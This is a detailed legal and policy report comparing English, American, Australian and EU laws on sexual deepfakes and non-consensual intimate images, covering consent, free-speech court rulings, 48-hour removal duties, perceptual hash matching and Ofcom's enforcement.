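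The Take It Down Act lets prosecutors in cases involving images of adults show either that the publisher intended harm or that publication caused it, and the harm may be psychological, financial or reputational. If the images are of minors, prosecutors must show intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone sexually. Federal law on child sexual abuse material separately covers the most explicit images, but a nude shared among classmates as a joke may not be covered by either law if prosecutors cannot show that the joke was meant to humiliate.

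Australia's Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 has no motive or harm requirement. It applies to anyone who sends sexual material of an adult over the internet or a phone network, knowing that the person does not consent or being reckless about whether they do. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also created or altered the material. Recklessness in Australian federal law means being aware of a substantial risk and unjustifiably taking it. A sender who never thought about consent may therefore not be reckless, but he would have no defence under English law, which requires a reasonable belief that the person consented.

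EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, sets minimum rules that member states must adopt by June 2027. States must criminalise making intimate images accessible to the public without consent, and producing a sexual fake and then making it accessible, where this is "likely to cause serious harm". Prosecutors must persuade a court that serious harm was likely, but need not prove that the victim actually suffered. The directive does not require states to punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it, or who sends one to a single friend, though states may adopt stricter rules.

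### The case for and against motive tests

A law that requires intent to cause distress does not cover people who act only for sexual gratification, for money, as a joke or to make what they claim is art. Adding sexual gratification as an alternative intent, as the British government first proposed for creating such images, would still leave out people who act as a joke and perhaps those who claim to be making art. Sellers could be harder to classify, because they want money but know their customers want sexual gratification.

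Motives are also difficult to prove unless the defendant has written them down, as some do. Baroness Owen quoted a forum request, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), from a man who found a woman attractive and thought a sexual fake would humble her. Solicitors Journal suggests that the difficulty of proving intent may help explain why the Metropolitan Police brought only three charges under the old offence in 2022.

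Criminal law needs some way to spare people who are careless or mistaken, such as someone who forwards the wrong attachment or posts a picture after a friend told him the model had approved. A narrow fault element may also help a law survive constitutional review, and US courts have looked at intent when deciding whether these statutes restrict too much speech. These are good reasons to have a fault element, but they do not show that it must be a motive. The English base offence already protects both people in these examples, because the first does not intend to share the picture and the second may reasonably believe the model consented.

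A motive test, such as asking whether someone wanted to distress the victim, mainly protects people who act deliberately and know that they have no consent. A few of them have good reasons, for example a police officer preserving evidence or a reporter whose story depends on the image. The Law Commission wanted the reasonable excuse defence for sharing to cover crime prevention, court proceedings, medicine, science, education and the public interest. That defence deals with such cases more precisely than a motive test does.

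Removing the motive test also extends the offence to teenagers who act thoughtlessly. Lord Ponsonby acknowledged concerns about criminalising children and said the government would work on education in schools. A motive test would not remove the risk of criminalising children, because teenagers often mean to humiliate.

The case for ignoring motive depends on the picture being intimate. People who put a colleague in a Santa costume or age his face for a retirement card rarely ask him first, and a base offence that ignored motive would make them criminals if it covered those edits.

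### One fake nude under three statutes

Suppose two 19-year-old students, Adam and Ben, share a flat. Adam copies a clothed photograph of his classmate Chloe from social media, runs it through a nudification tool and saves the result on his laptop without telling anyone. Three months later Ben borrows the laptop, finds the picture and posts it on a public forum as a joke. If Chloe were under 18, laws on child sexual abuse material would apply instead, and in England simply having the picture could be a crime.

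Under current English law, Adam committed an offence as soon as the tool produced the picture. He intended to create it, Chloe had not agreed, and he had no reason to think she had. Neither his silence nor a claim that he was only curious would help him. Typing the instruction probably counts as creating the image rather than requesting it, because a request must go to a person. He did not intentionally share the image by leaving the file on a laptop that someone else later opened.

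Prosecutors must charge a person who makes a non-consensual intimate image within three years of the day it was made, and within six months of having enough evidence. Magistrates' courts, which hear these cases, normally allow only six months from the offence. Baroness Owen wanted the limit to run from the day the victim found out. Under the current rule, if a victim discovers an image four years after it was made, the person who made it can no longer be charged with making it.

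Ben is guilty of the English base offence of sharing. His mistaken belief that the picture was real is no defence, because the law covers images that show or appear to show someone in an intimate state. He might say he assumed Chloe had sent it to Adam willingly, but sending a picture to one man is not consent to a stranger posting it. If his messages show that he wanted to humiliate her, he faces up to two years in prison instead of six months.

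The federal Take It Down Act does not apply to Adam, because he published nothing, but a state offence of creating such images, like the one in Texas, might. Ben did publish, and Chloe's distress satisfies the harm requirement even if he thought it was funny. However, he believed the photograph was genuine, and that mistake might help him. Congress wrote separate offences for real images and digital forgeries, so he could argue that he did not "knowingly publish" a forgery. Prosecutors would answer that he knew he was publishing an intimate picture of Chloe. A defendant should not benefit from being fooled by a good fake, but the Act's wording allows the argument.

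Australia's federal offence does not cover Adam either, because it concerns sending material and he sent none. Victoria's own creation offence could still apply to him. Ben's case depends on whether he saw a substantial risk that Chloe did not agree to the posting. He found a nude picture of her on another man's laptop and had never spoken to her about it, so a jury would probably infer that he saw the risk. If he persuaded the jury that he had never considered whether she agreed, he might be acquitted in Sydney, though an English court would convict him.

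All three statutes can therefore apply to Ben, and only the English one applies to Adam. Yet Ben could not have posted the picture if Adam had not made it, which illustrates Allen's point about the risk that makers create.

### What counts as consent

Under English sexual offences law, a person consents if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. The Take It Down Act requires an affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorisation, given without force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. Neither law treats silence, or agreement obtained by threats, as consent.

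The Law Commission recommended that consent to one act of taking or sharing an intimate image should not count as consent to any later one. Under the creation offence, consent can also be general, so an actress could approve a set of synthetic nude scenes without approving each frame. The rule for requests is more specific because consent depends on whom the request is addressed to. If a woman let her boyfriend ask one artist for a synthetic nude of her, he would still commit an offence by posting the same request on an open forum.

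Lord Ponsonby said in 2024, when asked whether any woman would agree to a sexual deepfake of herself, that it would be unwise to assume none would. Some performers sell synthetic images of themselves, and couples make them for each other. A complete ban would prohibit these images even when the people depicted consent.

People can usually withdraw consent to future uses. If Chloe agreed in June that her boyfriend could share a picture of her, then told him in July that he could not, posting it in August would be sharing without consent. The law protects her less once she has let the picture become public. In England, sharing an image is generally not an offence if it had already been shared publicly with the consent of the person shown, or if the sharer reasonably believed it had. Solicitors Journal criticises this rule because someone could send a performer's online pictures to her family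 to humiliate her and still rely on it. The Law Commission wanted the exemption to end if the person shown withdrew consent and the sharer knew it, but Parliament did not include that condition.

Withdrawing consent does not generally oblige anyone to delete images they already have. The Commission opposed a possession offence for adult images, partly because someone could commit it by forgetting where a file was stored. Parliament has since moved slightly in the other direction. Kingsley Napley describes a new offence in the 2026 Act of copying an intimate image that the sender made available only for a limited time, for example by screenshotting a disappearing message. Courts will also be able to order convicted offenders to delete images.

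Prosecutors must prove the absence of consent, and in England they must also prove that the defendant did not reasonably believe there was consent. A defendant who claims a reasonable excuse must prove it on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Lord Ponsonby stressed that victims never have to gather the evidence themselves, but the woman in the picture is usually the best witness to whether she agreed. If police find a hundred fake nudes on a seized phone, they may have to trace each woman, tell her that the picture exists and ask whether she consented.

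## What free-speech review has allowed

In the United States, a defendant whose conduct fits every element of one of these offences can still argue that the law is void because the First Amendment bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech". American courts count photographs and videos as speech, so a ban on sharing certain pictures restricts speech even if the sharer had no opinion to express. Between 2018 and 2022, the top courts of five states heard this argument against laws on non-consensual intimate imagery. All five upheld the laws, although lower courts had sided with the defendants. Those cases concerned real images. The reasons for upholding a law on fakes are less settled, and a federal judge has struck down a broader California law on political deepfakes.

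### What strict scrutiny requires

Strict scrutiny applies to laws that restrict speech because of its content. A law is content-based if someone has to look at the speech to know whether the law covers it. In *Ex parte Jones* (2021), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals gave the example that a ban on adults messaging children online is content-neutral, but a ban on sending children sexually explicit messages is content-based, because a police officer would have to read the message. Intimate image laws seem to be content-based too, since they cover nude images but not ordinary portraits.

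Judges presume a content-based law invalid. To save it, the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would serve that interest as well. The U.S. Supreme Court does not require a perfect fit, but few laws survive this test. Content-neutral laws face an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the law serve a substantial interest and not burden much more speech than necessary.

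A few kinds of speech receive little or no protection, among them obscenity, defamation, fraud, true threats and child pornography. Prosecutors usually argue first that intimate images belong on this list, because that would let them avoid strict scrutiny.

### The Minnesota ruling

In 2016 Michael Casillas dated a woman for three months, and she lent him her login for a television service. After they broke up, he used it to get into her other accounts, where he found a photograph and a video of her having sex with another man. She warned him that sharing them was a crime, but he sent the video to 44 people and posted it online. The trial court sentenced him to 23 months in prison.

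The Minnesota Court of Appeals reversed Casillas's conviction and struck down the law. It objected that prosecutors did not have to prove intent to harm, and that someone could be guilty who merely should have known that the person depicted did not consent. The Minnesota Supreme Court restored the law in *State v. Casillas* (2020).

The state justices first rejected prosecutors' attempt to avoid scrutiny by creating a new category of unprotected speech for substantial invasions of privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court accepts a new category only on persuasive evidence that governments have long banned that kind of speech, and it had already refused to create one for depictions of animal cruelty, violent video games or false statements. The state justices found too little evidence here. The existing categories, such as obscenity, also did not cover everything in the statute. For example, a man who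 shares a picture of his wife breastfeeding, against her wishes, may break the law if part of her nipple shows, but the picture is not obscene.

The state therefore had to justify the law, and the justices found its interest compelling. They wrote that the harm "largely speaks for itself" and cited research on post-traumatic stress, depression and suicide among victims, as well as cases of employers who had fired victims or set aside their applications. In a 2017 US survey, one in eight participants said someone had shared such images of them or threatened to.

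The justices then explained why the law was narrow enough. It covers only images that show a sexual act or the exposed intimate parts of an identifiable person. The sharer must have obtained or made the image in circumstances where he knew, or should have known, that the person expected privacy. He must share it intentionally, so an accidental post is not a crime, and without consent, so the law does not cover adult films or most advertising. The justices did not consider the consent requirement a hardship, because a person can ask permission, and they could not imagine an emergency that would require someone to share a private sexual image immediately.

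Seven exemptions protect people who might handle such images, including police, doctors, journalists, scientists and teachers. Casillas argued that the law would catch a photojournalist who published images of nude battle victims. The justices answered that the law exempts matters of public interest, which plainly include wars. The law also covers only speech on private matters, which the U.S. Supreme Court protects less strongly than speech on public affairs.

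Casillas also argued that civil lawsuits were a less restrictive remedy. The justices replied that the First Amendment limits civil and criminal laws alike, that criminal defendants have more procedural protection, and that a lawsuit could publicise the victim's name. They also rejected his claim that the law was overbroad, meaning that it covered too much protected speech relative to the speech it could lawfully punish. They reasoned that a law that survives strict scrutiny cannot be overbroad.

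The ruling is least convincing on whether a defendant must know that consent was missing. The justices relied on the requirement that sharing be intentional. That protects people who press the wrong button, but not a man who shares a picture on purpose in the mistaken belief that the woman agreed, if a jury thinks he should have known better. Publishers and press photographers had raised this objection, according to Media Coalition's *Minnesota v. Casillas*. It has become stronger since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness about how the words would be taken. A defendant could ask for the same protection under an intimate image law. The Supreme Court declined to hear Casillas's appeal in 2021, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

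### How other states reached the same result

Vermont's law is narrower than Minnesota's because it requires an intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person shown, or to profit. The sharing must also be something that would harm a reasonable person. Rebekah VanBuren had used a man's Facebook account to post naked pictures that another woman had sent him, and asked a police officer whether the woman had "learned her lesson". The opinion in *Vermont v. VanBuren* (Justia) compares the offence with uncontroversial bans on disclosing private information. For example, a doctor who reveals a patient's health records without permission can face a $50,000 fine and a year in prison, even though the ban restricts speech based on its content.

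The Vermont judges applied strict scrutiny and interpreted the law to require that the defendant knew the woman had not consented. They left open whether the Constitution also requires intent to harm. Justice Marilyn Skoglund dissented, writing that the state had no business "protecting people from their own folly", Courthouse News reported.

The judges upheld the law as constitutional but let the dismissal of the charge stand, because they held that a jury could not find that the woman reasonably expected privacy. She had sent the pictures to a man with whom she was not in a relationship, and prosecutors had no evidence that he had promised to keep them private or that she had asked him to. The privacy requirement had helped the law survive review, but it also meant that the law did not protect her.

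Bethany Austin saw her fiancé's messages with a neighbour, including naked pictures of the neighbour, because her fiancé's phone shared an account with her iPad. The couple separated, and he told relatives and friends that she was crazy. She replied with a letter giving her side of the story and enclosed four of the pictures. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the state's law on non-consensual intimate imagery under intermediate scrutiny. It considered the law content-neutral, because sharing the same picture is lawful if the person pictured consents, and held that the law regulated a purely private matter.

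The first reason is hard to accept. In answer to a similar argument, the Texas court said that the harm comes from the intimate nature of the pictures and that the Texas law did not restrict non-sexual disclosures. The second reason is more useful because it concerns what the First Amendment mainly protects. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, recommends the Illinois court's approach because strict scrutiny starts from a strong presumption against a law that protects another person's privacy.

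The Texas case depended on the wording of the statute, which required that the disclosure be intentional but specified no state of mind about the lack of consent. The judges supplied one, holding that the defendant must have known that he lacked consent or been reckless about it. They thought that without this requirement, the law would punish innocent people and raise serious constitutional doubts. Canizales (2021) reported in the Texas Tribune that someone who unknowingly shared such images would therefore not be guilty.

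The Texas judges suggested that victims could use copyright law against people who forward a picture without knowing the circumstances behind it. The Illinois judges had already explained why that remedy is poor. A victim must send the naked picture to the government to register her copyright, and if someone else took it, she usually doesn't own the copyright. The remedy is even weaker for a synthetic image, because she may own the copyright in the source photo but has no claim to the invented body.

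| Ruling | Level of scrutiny | What the sharer must know about consent | Motive or harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VanBuren*, Vermont | Strict | Knew there was none | Intent to harm or profit, and likely harm |
| *Austin*, Illinois | Intermediate | Knew or should have known | Neither |
| *Casillas*, Minnesota | Strict | Knew or should have known | Neither, for the basic offence |
| *Jones*, Texas | Strict | Knew, or was reckless | Actual harm |

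The Texas opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts, but a concurring judge in the Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals' *Ex parte Julie Ann Fairchild-Porche* (2021) remarked that his colleagues had followed it anyway. The Indiana Supreme Court also upheld its state's law in 2022. The defendant in that case had relied on the Minnesota and Texas rulings that higher courts had since reversed.

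### Why fakes need a different justification

Judges in all these cases relied heavily on privacy, treating the images as secrets that the victim had entrusted to one person or that someone had stolen. A fake reveals no secret, and Rosen points out in *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence* (2025) that an abuser can make one from ordinary photographs. For this reason Congress left the expectation of privacy out of the Take It Down Act's offence for digital forgeries, but that also left out one of the features that made the state laws narrow. Prosecutors who defend a law on fakes need to rely on another interest instead of privacy, and four are available.

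The Supreme Court made it difficult to justify regulating AI alterations on the ground of deception in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such lies. Six justices found the law invalid. Four of them concluded that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements, and that the public could answer this lie by exposing it. They accepted laws against perjury, fraud and pretending to speak for the government. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a more lenient test and observed that valid laws against falsehood usually require proof of specific harm to identifiable victims, or apply only in contexts where such harm is likely.

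Punishing a fake nude is easier to justify than punishing Alvarez's lie about winning a military medal, because the fake concerns one identifiable person and harms her, much as a defamatory statement does. Exposing the fake is also a poor remedy. The Texas court cited *Alvarez* when it wrote that victims "cannot counterspeak their way out" of such a violation. The judges had real pictures in mind, but when a woman tells her employer that a video of her is fake, the employer has still seen it. The law cannot rest on deception alone, however, because a fake that is labeled as fake deceives nobody.

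A law meant to protect dignity could cover a fake image even if its caption says it is fake, but American courts have been reluctant to let states restrict speech for that reason alone. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. It held that public figures cannot recover damages for emotional distress caused by a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for the truth. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Court also protected a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral with signs thanking God for dead soldiers. A general ban on degrading pictures of real people would cover many cartoons, and courts would probably strike it down.

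The idea that people should control their own identity is older than laws on non-consensual intimate imagery. Judges in both Vermont and Illinois quoted an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who wanted a legal remedy for "the unauthorized circulation of portraits of private persons". Many states let people sue over commercial use of their name or face. Those claims mostly concern advertising and merchandise, and courts limit them when the use is expressive, so they do not show that a state may imprison someone for making an unwanted portrait.

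Sexual autonomy is the strongest of the four. The Texas judges described the wrong partly as a violation of "bodily autonomy", and McGlynn's argument about lost control extends that reasoning to sexual fakes. Legislators can also confine the law to sexual images, which helps it meet the narrow-tailoring requirement.

Some cases about children support this view. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real child. It noted that altered pictures of real children were different because they affected those children's interests, but it did not decide whether a ban on them was valid. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had put a girl's face on a picture of adults having sex and sent it to her. The court accepted that nobody had abused a child to make the picture, but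 it applied strict scrutiny and found a compelling interest in protecting minors from the harm. Courts give governments more room to protect children than adults, so these cases apply to adults only by analogy.

### Political deepfakes

Laws on political deepfakes rely mainly on deception and concern public figures. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself the ultimate diversity hire. California responded with a law against materially deceptive election content, including images and audio that falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law applied for months around an election, and people who had only received the content could sue. Satirists had to add a label in letters as large as any other text in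 the video, which in Kohls's case would have filled the screen.

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of this law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes could damage elections, but held that the law restricted far more than defamation and similar falsehoods, and that political opponents could respond to a misleading video with their own speech. He also rejected a second law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for their users' posts.

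Kohls's video concerned a presidential candidate in an election year, whereas the intimate pictures of Austin's neighbour concerned nobody outside two families. A candidate can also reply to a fake speech, and voters may care about the reply. The California law had another weakness, since it did not depend on consent and a stranger who disliked a video could sue even if the candidate did not mind it.

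Minnesota's law is closer to the intimate image model. It covers a deepfake only if a reasonable person would take it for real, the person shown did not consent, and whoever spread it meant to injure a candidate or influence an election. Kohls challenged that law too. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it, and an appeals court upheld that decision later that year. The judges reasoned that Kohls labelled his videos as parody and so faced little risk under the law, while his co-plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. They did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. The platform X sued Minnesota's attorney general over the law in April 2025, and xAI, the maker of Grok, has separately sued the same official over rules for image tools.

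A court could uphold the Minnesota law as applied to a convincing fake of a candidate confessing to a crime, because such a fake resembles defamation. The law would be harder to uphold for a fake that shows her repeating something she once wrote in a cloned voice, because it would also deceive voters but would not clearly injure her.

### The European approach

European courts weigh the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights against freedom of expression under Article 10, and give neither automatic priority. They do not start from a presumption against laws that restrict speech by content. The European Court of Human Rights considers whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is, how the publisher obtained the material, and what consequences followed.

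In *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021), the court dealt with fake profiles as well as intimate pictures. Valeriya Volodina had left a violent partner. From 2016 someone published intimate photographs of her, first through her own social media account and later through new profiles in her name, and added her son's classmates and teacher as contacts. She also found a tracking device in her bag. Russian police took almost two years to open a criminal case. By the time they established that her former partner had made the fake profiles, it was too late to prosecute him.

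The court held unanimously that Russia had violated Article 8. It treated the photographs, the profiles and the tracking together as cyberviolence serious enough to require a criminal-law response. Because private life under Article 8 includes a person's identity and psychological integrity as well as secrets, the judges did not need to separate the false profiles from the real photographs, and the American difficulty over privacy and falsity hardly arises.

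The case is a limited precedent for fakes. The photographs were real, and nobody argued that the former partner had a right to publish them, so the judges did not have to balance his freedom of expression against her private life. The ruling requires states to provide effective protection but gives little guidance on how broad an offence may be.

European law protects more than sexual images of a person. In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 after a clinic's photographer took non-sexual pictures of a newborn baby without the parents' consent and the clinic refused to hand over the negatives. The court considered a person's image one of the main attributes of personality, which the person should normally be able to control. By that reasoning, a state could probably give people a civil remedy against a realistic edit that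 changes their race or age. Courts would still have to weigh that remedy against the interests of satire and news reporting, and criminal penalties would need a stronger justification than damages.

### What drafters can take from the rulings

American legislators have the most room to regulate an image when it is sexual, realistic and shows an identifiable private person. A law on fakes cannot rely on the expectation of privacy to stay narrow, so it has to rely on these limits instead. Drafters who want the law to cover labelled fakes should justify it on the grounds of sexual autonomy, not deception.

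Recklessness about consent is the safer fault standard. Courts in Illinois and Minnesota upheld laws that also punish people who should have known there was no consent, but those rulings predate *Counterman*. England's offences, which convict a sharer who honestly but unreasonably believed in consent, would face the same objection in an American court. A motive requirement seems to be optional, since the Illinois and Minnesota laws have none for the basic offence. The Vermont judges did not address the question, so a cautious drafter might still add one.

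Laws need exemptions for matters of public concern, especially when they extend beyond sexual images. A fake nude of a mayor contributes little to debate about her record, but an edit that dresses her as a prisoner may be an ordinary political joke. Drafters can also let the depicted person decide whether to bring a civil case, which California did not do.

Legislators also need evidence of harm from the particular alteration they want to restrict. Minnesota's lawyers could point to surveys, medical research and cases of employees being dismissed. A state that wanted to punish unwanted edits of weight or skin colour would have to produce comparable evidence and explain why defamation or harassment law was not enough.

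## Removal on request and the matching of copies

Convicting the person who posted an image does not take it off the internet. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, note that American state laws concentrate on punishing offenders and give victims little help with removal. Until 2026, an American victim could fill in the platform's complaint form, but federal immunity for users' posts left the platform mostly free to ignore it. If she had taken the picture herself, she could instead send a copyright notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which meant giving her full name and address. Congress and the British Parliament have since passed laws requiring platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours.

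### The American duty, step by step

Suppose Ben posted the fake nude of Chloe on a public forum that consists mostly of users' pictures. The removal duty in the U.S. Take It Down Act applies to the forum because it covers any public website, app or online service that primarily provides a forum for user content, including messages, images, videos, games and audio files. The duty also covers sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. The Act exempts broadband providers, email, and sites that mainly carry content they have chosen themselves, such as a newspaper's site with a comment section. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, think the test applies to each service separately, so a shoe company that runs a photo forum for customers may have to comply.

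Chloe must send the forum a written request that contains:

- her signature, on paper or electronic, or that of someone she has authorised
- enough information for the forum to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant facts
- contact details

A person requesting removal does not have to prove who they are, own any copyright or swear to anything under penalty of perjury. In its guide for businesses, the FTC asks platforms to give each request a tracking number and to consider how people without an account can submit a request.

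The forum must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes uncertainty over which efforts are reasonable. It is also unclear whether "identical" covers a copy saved at lower quality, which looks the same to a viewer but is a different file. A platform could argue that "known" covers only copies that someone has reported. The FTC, however, tells platforms that they must find duplicates themselves and that victims need not report them. Congress did not require platforms to stop the same picture from being posted again later, and the FTC only suggests that they consider it.

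A platform is not liable for taking down a picture in good faith if the circumstances made unlawful publication apparent, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Congress gave no matching protection to a platform that leaves a picture up in good faith, though such a platform violates the law only if it fails to "reasonably comply."

Chloe cannot sue the forum under the Act for ignoring her, because Congress left enforcement to the FTC. The agency began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026 and can seek $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). Under its general statute, each day of a continuing failure counts separately, so a forum that ignored Chloe for thirty days could in theory owe about $1.6 million. The week before enforcement began, the FTC's chairman sent reminders to fifteen companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit and Match Group. FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down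 your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to complain to the agency online if a platform has not acted after 48 hours.

### The British duty and the register

The British deadline owes something to a television presenter. Christina Trevanion, the host of *Bargain Hunt*, had struggled to get explicit deepfakes of herself taken down, and she inspired the amendment that peers debated in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The government then wrote its own version into the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The two countries chose the same number of hours but different rules around it:

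| | Take It Down Act | UK duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Public platforms that mainly host users' content, and sites that regularly publish these images | Services where users share content, and search engines |
| What they must do | Remove the reported picture | Run proportionate systems designed to remove it |
| Copies | "Known identical copies" | Content the provider identifies as "the same, or substantially the same" |
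| Stated grounds for refusing | None | The content is not intimate image content, or the reporter is neither the person shown nor acting for them |
| Penalty | $53,088 per violation | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and prosecution for defying an Ofcom decision |
| In force | 19 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

The British duty concerns a platform's systems, so one missed picture does not necessarily put the platform in breach. The person reporting must declare that the content is an intimate image, that she is the person shown or acts for that person, and that she is making the report in good faith and it is true to the best of her knowledge. If the platform refuses, she can use a faster complaints procedure.

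British platforms must also make a harder judgment, because content qualifies for removal only if posting it amounts to the English offence of sharing an intimate image without consent. The exceptions to that offence therefore limit removal too. In the American Act, the exceptions for matters of public concern and voluntary exposure in public apply to the crime but not to the removal duty, so a war photograph that shows a naked casualty could be lawful to publish and still be open to a removal request. The British definition also leaves out the new offence of sharing semen-defaced images, so a woman whose staff portrait someone has defaced this way cannot use the 48-hour rule unless the picture also shows her in an intimate state.

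Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the duty. If it finds a breach, it can issue a confirmation decision, a formal ruling that may list steps the company must take. A company that fails, without a reasonable excuse, to take a step concerning intimate images commits a crime. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the Lords that senior executives could be personally liable. She also promised regulations that would let Ofcom require services to report and publish their average removal times.

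The Act also provides for trusted flaggers, organisations that can report images to platforms and internet providers and help them judge whether an image qualifies. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that ministers can set up an intimate image register, charge platforms fees for it, require them to remove and block the images it lists, and create penalties of up to £3 million. Levitt expected the Revenge Porn Helpline to be the flagger. The government's announcement, *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours*, says the aim is for a victim to report an image once and for every platform then to remove it and block new uploads.

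That aim is not yet law. The powers over flaggers and the register took effect with the removal duty on 29 June 2026, but ministers still have to set the register's working rules in regulations, which they plan to write after an evaluation, according to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. Ofcom promised to consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes to reflect the 48-hour duty. Deletion orders against convicted offenders had no start date as of July.

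### How software recognises a copy

Removing copies and blocking new ones both depend on hash matching. A hash is a short string of digits that software calculates from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar strings for pictures that look similar.

PDQ, a widely used perceptual hash that Facebook released in 2019, represents a picture as 256 bits. The software shrinks the picture to a small greyscale version and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark in it. It writes a one for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a zero for the rest. This discards colour and fine detail. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. The pictures match if that count, called the distance, is at or below a set threshold, commonly 31.

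Suppose Chloe hashes the picture that Ben posted, and a platform compares four later uploads with it. The numbers are invented, but they show how such hashes typically behave:

| Upload | First 16 of 256 bits | Distance | Match at 31? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of Ben's picture | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 | Yes |
| Copy saved at lower quality | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 10 | Yes |
| Mirror image | 1110 0111 1011 0000 | 128 | No |
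| New fake of Chloe, made from a different photograph | 0011 1001 0110 1000 | 126 | No |

Saving the picture at lower quality changes thousands of pixels slightly but barely affects the broad pattern of light and dark, so ten bits of the hash change. Flipping the picture reverses about half of the patterns, but a platform can catch the flipped copy by also hashing a mirrored version. The software treats the new fake as an unrelated picture, even though it shows the same woman.

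Unrelated pictures differ on average at 128 of the 256 positions, with a standard deviation of 8, so a distance of 31 is about twelve standard deviations below the average. If the bits were independent coin tosses, an unrelated picture would come that close about once in 10<sup>37</sup> comparisons. Accidental matches are more common than that because real photographs share layouts, such as a face in front of a plain wall, but a platform can still safely use a threshold of 31. It could not usefully raise the threshold to catch the new fake, because at 126 over 40% of unrelated pictures would also match.

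A second fake made from the same holiday snapshot might match the first if the tool kept Chloe's pose and the beach behind her. To find other fakes of her, a platform would need face recognition, which would also flag her ordinary photographs and require scanning everyone else's faces. Hash matching therefore works well against reposted images but poorly against newly generated ones.

StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets victims use this method before an image spreads. Chloe would select the picture on her phone, which would calculate the hash and send only the hash to the service. Participating platforms then compare new uploads with the list. The service accepts AI fakes as well as real photographs, as SWGfL's chief executive explains in an announcement by Ofcom (2026). The American service Take It Down does the same for people under 18.

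Victims need a copy of the picture to hash it. Chloe could do nothing while Adam's fake was only on his laptop, because she did not know about it. To protect privacy, StopNCII never receives the picture, so it cannot check that the picture is intimate or that it shows the person who hashed it. Someone could submit the hash of an embarrassing news photograph, and a platform that blocked every match without reviewing it would censor the photograph.

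### Ofcom's autumn measures

Ofcom has since moved from removal on request to prevention. In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), published in May, Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services use hash matching, with a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The recommendation took effect on 30 September. A service can use another method if it shows that the method is equally effective. The maximum fine is again 10% of worldwide revenue.

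Under the recommendation, a match leads to a judgement about whether the content is illegal, which gives some protection against hashes submitted in bad faith, provided a person looks at the content. Ofcom also issued draft guidance in May on how much of the matched material people should review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released draft guidance on human review* (2026).

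By 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk, and several were installing StopNCII's system, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several others had blocked British visitors instead. Blocking hides the picture from viewers in Britain, perhaps including the victim's employer, but anyone abroad or using software that disguises their location can still see it.

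Further code changes went to Parliament on 16 November, but they mainly concern child abuse and terrorist material. In the ministerial statement *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) says Ofcom will consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against a wider range of harms.

### Testing whether platforms act

An experiment on X provides the best evidence that platforms respond to law more than to their own promises. Qiwei and colleagues generated 50 realistic nude images of people who do not exist, to avoid exposing real victims, and posted them from ten accounts. They then posed as the people shown and reported 25 images through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 through DMCA copyright notices. They monitored the images for 21 days after the last report.

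X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 images in the nudity group and did not penalize the five accounts that had posted them. The researchers released the results in September 2024.

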